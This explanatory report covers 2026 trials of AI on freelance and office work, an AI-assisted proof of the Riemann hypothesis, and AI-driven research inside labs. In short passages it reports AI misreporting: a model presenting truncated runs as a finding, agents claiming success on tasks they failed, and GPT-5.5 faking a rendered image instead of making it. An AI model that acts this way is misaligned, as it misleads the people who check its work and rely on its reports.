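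Cost per answer also matters more in some fields than in others, since a cheap specialised model saves more money when there are many answers to give. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task in its test suite at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. A doctor with one question about a difficult case can afford either price. A short prediction costs far less than these long tasks, but a company that makes millions of predictions may still prefer to give up a little accuracy for speed. On TabArena, tuned CatBoost rates 22 points below the combined LightGBM models but predicts 66 times as fast.

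## Trials of AI on whole jobs and projects

Paid work seldom has a single right answer, so it is harder to score than a chess move or an exam question. The client may have only a rough idea of what they want, the work can take hundreds of small steps, and somebody decides at the end whether it is worth the money. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give further reasons why benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects. Test designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. Developers also sometimes train their models for the tests.

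Several teams have therefore given AI whole pieces of paid work and judged the results as a client or an employer would.

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking, and with some additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. One project is a set of interior designs for an apartment, and another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost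 $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

The AI receives the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators compare the two pieces of work, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as what they had paid for. The team had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the AI's work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. However, the team re-examined all the work that the evaluators had accepted.

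In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators judged 46% of all the AI work to be poor and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% included corrupted files. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These models also worked under better conditions than the first agents, which had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional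 programs and a second AI agent to criticise their work.

Better conditions can't explain the whole rise. Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same set-up. (Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.)

### Office tasks

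To build GDPval, OpenAI's researchers chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, all from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. They had an average of 14 years' experience, according to Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*. In one task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model plays a police firearms coordinator who must write a report for the chief on buying new rifles.

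Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and either pick the better one or call a tie. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

Later scores are harder to interpret because anyone can download 220 of the tasks. In September 2026, Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers, compared models' scores on the original public tasks with their scores on an extended version. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%, and Fable 5 from 78.6% to 65.3%. Harder questions could explain the lower scores, but the ranking also changed. Of the five leading models, Fable 5 scored lowest on the old tasks and highest on the new ones, as one would expect if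 some developers had, deliberately or not, fitted their models to the public tasks.

OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2 in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Why the two tests disagree

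In February 2026, the best AI matched professionals on 74% of tasks in one test and 4% in the other.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical product | Designs, 3D models, video and sound | Documents and spreadsheets |
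| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

Both tests set much the same standard for success, which is work at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham suggested two other causes, the length of the freelance projects and the general weakness of AI models with images, sound and video. Length now looks unlikely, because when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the long ones. The kind of work is therefore the better explanation. An AI model can write a report directly, but to make a good 3D model it has to operate a design program and notice what looks wrong on the screen.

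Neither test covers all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, which probably made their test easier. But they also left out some programming, one of AI's strengths, because evaluators could not easily judge back-end work in a web browser.

Both tests also give the model the information it needs, whereas an office worker usually has to find it. Artificial Analysis built a messier test, AA-Briefcase, with 91 tasks from four multi-week projects. The model has to search thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5, the best model, met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

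### A research group tests its own work

Early in 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI several tasks from his own job, and it failed them all. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he writes that an article by Opus 4.5 looked fine on the surface but had so many problems with style and accuracy that he would rather start again.

His colleagues then turned this into a regular test, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They grade the results by hand against the criteria they would apply to an employee. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the tasks, because the criteria it met may have been the easy ones. Every task would still have needed to be revised or started over.

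For example, in a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the report might have believed it.

Hong (2026) describes the November round, which covered six models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. None of the six met the full employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred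 their own work to better work by people.

The score of zero tasks is partly a result of how Epoch runs the test. When Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on most first tries, Epoch removed that task and partly automated it in its daily work. A test that drops tasks as AI masters them will always make AI look unready, so the average scores are a better measure of progress. But those averages come from a single organisation with a small set of tasks and its own house style.

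### How small errors add up

An AI can get almost every step of a job right and still fail at the job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the AI gets each one right 97% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.97^20, or about 54%. With 100 steps, it is about 5%.

An AI that checks its work can succeed much more often. If it finds and fixes 80% of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 3% to 0.6%, and a 20-step job succeeds 89% of the time.

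| Share of errors found and fixed | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 5% |
| 20% | 62% | 9% |
| 50% | 74% | 22% |
| 80% | 89% | 55% |
| 95% | 97% | 86% |

Current models are poor at checking their own work. In an analysis of workflows that span several office programs, reported in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Claude Opus claimed success in 72% of the cases where it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

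The Center for AI Safety found that adding a separate AI critic improved the freelance work. But a critic may have the same weaknesses as the AI doing the work. When the centre tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the judge's approvals were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to render a picture of a bathroom from its own 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model, which was crude and had no textures.

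The calculation also predicts that AI will fail more often on longer jobs, but on the Remote Labor Index it doesn't. One reason is that hours of human work are a bad measure of how many chances an AI has to go wrong. For example, an AI can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Another reason is that AI is more likely to fail at some steps than others. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it reliably. If a project includes a step like that, the AI will probably fail the project however short it is, and a critic that spots the error can't help if the worker can't fix it.

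### What the trials can show about full automation

Even one job that AI can't do shows that full automation has not arrived, and these trials include many. A perfect score on them would not prove that it had, though. Brand and Burnham expect that AI able to pass all these tests would change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. In the economists' weak-link models, those remaining tasks would limit output.

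Most of the scores also leave out cost. Suppose a client always tries the AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. At the average price of $633 and a success rate of 15.8%, the AI saves the client about $100 per project in freelancers' fees. An attempt pays only if it costs less than that, including the cost of checking the result. Fable 5's budget was $150. The saving is smaller if the AI succeeds mainly at cheaper projects, as in the first round, when Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% by value.

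Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Price may not remain an obstacle, however. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task.

Trust depends on how predictable a system is as well as on its average score. Mercor (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model on its test of office work, yet it succeeded on all four attempts for only 56.3% of the tasks. An employer who can't predict which attempt will fail has to check them all, and still needs an expert if only an expert can do the checking, as with the fake bathroom.

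None of these trials covers physical work. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of their many tasks. Robots are improving too. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for that purpose. This result doesn't show whether the model could safely control a real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

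Finally, a trial measures AI's performance at one moment, and scores are rising fast. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in roughly eight months. It would reach 100% in about eight more months if it kept growing by the same factor, but would take more than four years if it kept gaining the same number of points. Two scores are too few to tell which projection is more accurate, and progress may slow when only the hardest projects remain.

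Even steady progress could bring sudden changes at work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of abrupt jumps. But an employer hands over a task only when the AI's work is good enough to use. When a model goes from meeting 65% of Epoch's criteria to meeting 82%, someone still has to correct every piece of work, but a similar gain after that could remove the need for correction.

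## Whether people can follow what superhuman systems find

Anyone who corrects an AI's work has to see what is wrong with it, which is hard if the AI is better at the work than they are. In chess, Go and parts of mathematics, AI systems have found things that no person had found, so these fields offer evidence on whether people can understand such discoveries or can only check and use them.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

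In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that the program AlphaZero has and people lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. The team assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, so that positions where the idea is present get a high weighted sum. It looked for the weights in three steps:

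1. It collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The ideas that decide such positions are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, it took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred, and some worse sequences that the search had also explored.
3. A program then found the simplest weights (those with the smallest total size) that gave the preferred sequence a higher sum than the worse ones at every step.

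If a layer had only three numbers, 5, 2 and 1 in the preferred sequence and 1, 2 and 1 in a worse one, the weights 1, 0 and 0 would be enough to distinguish the two sequences, because only the first number differs.

Many of the concepts this produced were useless for teaching, either because strong players already knew them or because they applied to only one position. The team therefore used two filters.

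The first filter was teachability. The team took an early, weaker snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped. Snapshots trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was novelty. The team ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted mathematical building blocks from each group. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's building blocks reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' did, whatever the number of blocks used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

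Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
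| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposes Black's king, which makes the seemingly wasteful detour worthwhile. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Chess players already knew how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but this way of combining the two was new. The grandmaster who studied the concept called it useful but "not natural", and went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

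The sample is tiny, and the team calls the study a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. The team reports that the average gain is statistically significant, but a cruder test that counts only rises and falls is less favourable. If the teaching had done nothing, eight or more of the ten changes would still be rises in about one experiment in 18. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. The lessons may therefore have only prompted the players to look for strange moves, though the team thinks that players of this strength do so anyway.

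The team's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, concluded that the knowledge AlphaZero encodes beyond existing human knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this only for concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, and only for some of the best players alive, who still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

### Go players after AlphaGo

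In Go, far more people have had years to learn from the machines. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost all three games of a match against AlphaGo in 2017. Afterwards he said that no human had even "touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts.

A free program of the same type came out that year. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of players' decisions, which had been fairly stable, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. The program was probably the cause, because Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

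According to the review, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that players' moves became more novel after the programs appeared, and that more novel play was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* adds that Shin and colleagues saw a remarkable increase in opening innovation in games from 2018 to 2021.

Some of this is imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017, people have increasingly chosen the moves that a program like AlphaGo Zero would choose. Even a move that is new to human play can be copied from the program. The data therefore show that people can use what the machines found, but are weaker evidence that people know why the moves work. A player who has memorised an opening without understanding it has to work out the next moves without the program's help as soon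 as the opponent plays something else.

The best human players also remain far behind the best Go programs. No person has had a Go rating above 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians, unlike Go players, can prove that an answer is right. In November 2026, this let people know that an AI's discovery was correct before anyone understood it.

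The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers thin out along the number line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a computer-checkable proof of about 17 million lines in Lean. The code filled more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

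Independent confirmation came a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The communities confirmed four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result.
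- Two independent tools agreed that the code proved this statement and not some easier one.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in the others, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the statement in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

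Alpöge was open about how much he did not understand. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he knew, but then Claude "far outpaced" him. In a footnote reported by the Hindustan Times, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He particularly lacked expertise in higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Claude also suggested the length of a chain of constructions on which the argument depends.

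Alpöge also said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too poor to post. Many reports repeated the number, which made the proof sound far too long for anyone to read. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that he had been joking and apologised, so the number is not evidence of how hard the proof is to understand.

The lack of understanding was real, however. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge, but wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different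 things".

Before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians had already begun to confirm proofs without fully understanding them. In 2020 the prize-winning mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the proof checker Lean to check one of his arguments, because nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed it after half a year. But Scholze could explain his proof to anyone willing to learn the subject, whereas in November 2026 nobody could explain the whole of Alpöge's.

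### Getting the ideas out

Within days, volunteers had mapped the code and found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools it needed, including many mature theories that human mathematicians had developed but nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Most of the code was therefore not new reasoning. The volunteers also tried to delete everything the final theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

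Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two new versions. One had about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and the other was more readable, at about 300,000 lines. Sernau said he had replaced defined terms with their full definitions, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. He then looked for shortcuts across what had been separate files and repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Throughout, the checkers could detect whether a simplification had broken anything.

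The overall plan turns out to be fairly short. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide that links each part of the argument to the code, divides it into three stages:

1. The hard part puts a ceiling on how far certain weighted counts of primes can rise above their expected values. For numbers up to x, the ceiling is only slightly higher than the square root of x, and it holds throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
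2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line at 1/2 would push the counts through that ceiling, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has broken the central argument into 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the argument's main ideas as constructing objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Whole numbers give a simple illustration of why these properties conflict, since zero is the only one that is both divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size.

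Fuller accounts are still rough. Rubinstein's draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and left several intermediate results without a readable proof. Two other expositions have 1,155 and 1,687 pages. At ten pages a day, the shorter one would take about four months to read, whereas 250,000 pages would have taken 68 years. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians to produce a readable proof of 10,000 pages or fewer, possibly 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*.

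AI also did much of the explaining. Claude wrote both the shorter code and the accompanying notes, according to heise online's *Riemann hypothesis*, and Rubinstein used three AI systems for his draft. Lean checks the code but not the English, so an explanation can be fluent and wrong even when the proof is right. Readers can at least compare each paragraph with the code it describes, whereas a bank customer can't make a similar check on the explanation a lender's model generates for a refusal.

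Nobody knows yet how many of the proof's ideas are new. Many mathematicians had assumed that a proof would need a new theory. In March, Terence Tao gave this as one reason the problem was prized, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks, at first glance, that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from earlier work. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell whether it contains deep new concepts or relies on existing techniques. The tools listed in the guide are mostly established subjects, such as theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. The proof may combine familiar parts in a new way, as AlphaZero's bishop move did.

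There may also be a proof produced without AI, which would mean people could have settled the question on their own. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford disclosed a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which mathematicians are still working through.

### Shorter proofs

Two other AI proofs from the same autumn were much easier to read. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians saw as a step towards proving it, with a 199-page paper that the AI had written. Readers complained about the AI's explanations, but by late November they had recognised many familiar ideas in the proof. Keating said that people had toyed with these ideas without having the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. By his account, the AI was better than people at combining what they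 already knew, which Vinge would have called weak superhumanity.

The other is a paper of only five pages, which Anthropic released under Claude's name on 2 December. It settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the rule never moves anything out of. For example, the axis of a rotation in ordinary space is an invariant subspace, because the rotation leaves the points on it where they are. Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded operator there (one that can't stretch things without limit) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

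Claude built an operator that has none. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method, which starts with operators on finite spaces that reduce everything to zero when applied often enough. For example, repeatedly shifting a list to the right turns 3, 1, 4 into 0, 3, 1, then 0, 0, 3, then 0, 0, 0. Claude linked larger and larger operators of this kind through tiny disturbances, and the counterexample is the limit of that sequence.

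Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and could trace where it came from. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that the idea began with a September manuscript from OpenAI on a weaker problem. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had the proof by 14 November. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an outside group rebuilt the 3,640-line Lean version, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that its formal statement was the invariant subspace problem.

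Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve the problem, yet its solution fits on five pages. How hard a proof is to find is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to follow.

In 2023 Per Enflo and C. W. Neville posted preprints that reached the opposite conclusion, that every such operator has an invariant subspace. The counterexample in Claude's paper implies that both preprints contain a mistake, but the paper does not show where. Anyone who wants to know why those arguments looked convincing will have to go through them.

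### What lasting incomprehensibility would look like

None of these discoveries has yet proved permanently beyond human understanding. The Riemann proof was opaque when it appeared, but within ten days it was less than a hundredth of its original length and had a readable outline. That fits poorly with Yampolskiy's picture of a scientist explaining quantum physics to a small child. But the work is still at an early stage, and the remaining 1,000 pages or so may contain a step that people cannot follow.

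The case that some findings are incomprehensible to people would be stronger if there were a proof that people and AI could not shorten any further after years of effort, and that nobody could learn one piece at a time because the pieces made no sense separately. Length alone is not enough, because mathematicians routinely rely on long arguments by learning what each part establishes and trusting others on the details.

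Schut and colleagues' experiment suggests a practical test, which is to give mathematicians the best available explanation and see whether they can then solve related problems that they couldn't solve before. If an AI kept solving such problems and its students never improved, however it taught them, the knowledge would be out of their reach in a meaningful sense. Reciting the proof would not count as understanding on this test, and neither would extending the method if AI did the work. The company Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions, but that alone does not show that any person understands the method.

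Some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read. If a program could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians have known since 1936 that no program can decide this for arithmetic, so some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Nobody knows whether these include any theorems that mathematicians care about.

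The cases so far may also be unusually easy for people to follow. People chose the problems and wrote most of the definitions in Mathlib, and language models learned mathematics largely from human texts. A later system that formed its own concepts might be much harder to follow. AlphaZero did not learn from human games, and the grandmasters still seem to have picked up some of its ideas. But chess has fixed rules and only six kinds of piece, so its ideas may be easier to pick up than those in other fields.

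### Where no program can check the answer

Mathematics is also a favourable case because people can trust a proof before they understand it. Medicine and public policy have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and this affects explanation as well as trust.

Sernau could cut a proof to a fraction of its length because a checker would have caught any mistake. If officials cut an AI's 500-page economic plan to ten pages they can follow, no program will warn them if they have removed the part that made it work. They can ask the AI for its reasons, but they can't tell whether those reasons are complete, or even whether they are the real ones.

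A track record can sometimes replace understanding. Go players adopted the programs' openings because they won games, and doctors can prescribe a drug that works in trials without knowing how it works. But building a track record takes many similar cases. If an AI's advice raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 400 decisions with the advice and as many without it. A chess program can play that many games in an afternoon, and a large hospital may see that many patients in a few months, but a government decides whether to sign a particular peace treaty only once.

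## What has been observed inside AI laboratories

AI companies can build a track record much faster than a government can, because their researchers assign work to AI every day and the companies keep the logs. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders see some of these records. Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun, in the weak sense that AI does a growing share of the research on its successors. It is much harder to measure how much faster the successors improve as a result.

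### Research tasks that agents finish alone

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that the estimated success rate of coding agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

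These were tasks that OpenAI's researchers wanted done. For each session in the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, so an "intern" that can handle several days' work under direction may still fail most half-day tasks when working alone.

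Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks launching them and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

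OpenAI warned that its agents' success rate may have improved partly because researchers choose which tasks to give them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers stop handing over the jobs that usually go wrong, the rate rises even if the agents are no better. If they hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, the rate understates the progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the same data with forecasts based on benchmarks. He finds that the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real research is messier.

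Agent use has grown faster than success. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, 62% more than in September. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from half a day in May. But these figures measure only what goes into research, which can include an agent running all night on an idea that doesn't work.

A survey of 101 research staff gives a better hint of the agents' value. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. That means valuing six colleagues with agents as much as ten without, which implies a productivity gain of about 1.7 times. When asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's supply, which implies a gain of about 1.4 times. Both figures are based on opinions about a hypothetical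 trade.

### Choosing what to try

Faster coding helps less if people must still choose which experiments to run. If AI could choose well, it would also ease the shortage of compute that some growth models treat as a limit, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer chips. Infobae reports that some OpenAI staff say agents still lack taste in research, though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

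In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them sometimes, so this test can't detect superhuman judgement. A better test would let people and models each design experiments, have the same coding agent run them all, and compare the results.

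METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried another approach, which compares the cost of the whole job for AI and for people. Its test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and that each further 1% reduction costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, whereas people might have gained 4% for the same money. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better. The record was already highly optimised, so the remaining gains may have been unusually hard to find.

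### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose that AI makes 80% of the work in a research project instant and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took ten weeks now takes two, so research is five times as fast, and no improvement in the 80% can make it any faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

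times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that work is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that work is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

OpenAI's uneven success rates matter for the same reason. If research time were split equally between monitoring runs, launching them and writing serving code, and agents finished their successful tasks instantly and wasted no time on the others, research would go 1.9 times as fast at the October rates. If agents never failed at monitoring, this would rise only to 2.1, but if they wrote serving code as reliably as they monitor runs, it would rise to 2.8.

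The law assumes the mix of work stays the same, but researchers with cheap agents may change it. They might test ten variants of an idea where they used to test one. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though it adds that its computing power had also grown significantly.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By Amdahl's law, the company as a whole could speed up that much only if AI made 92% of its research work instant. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

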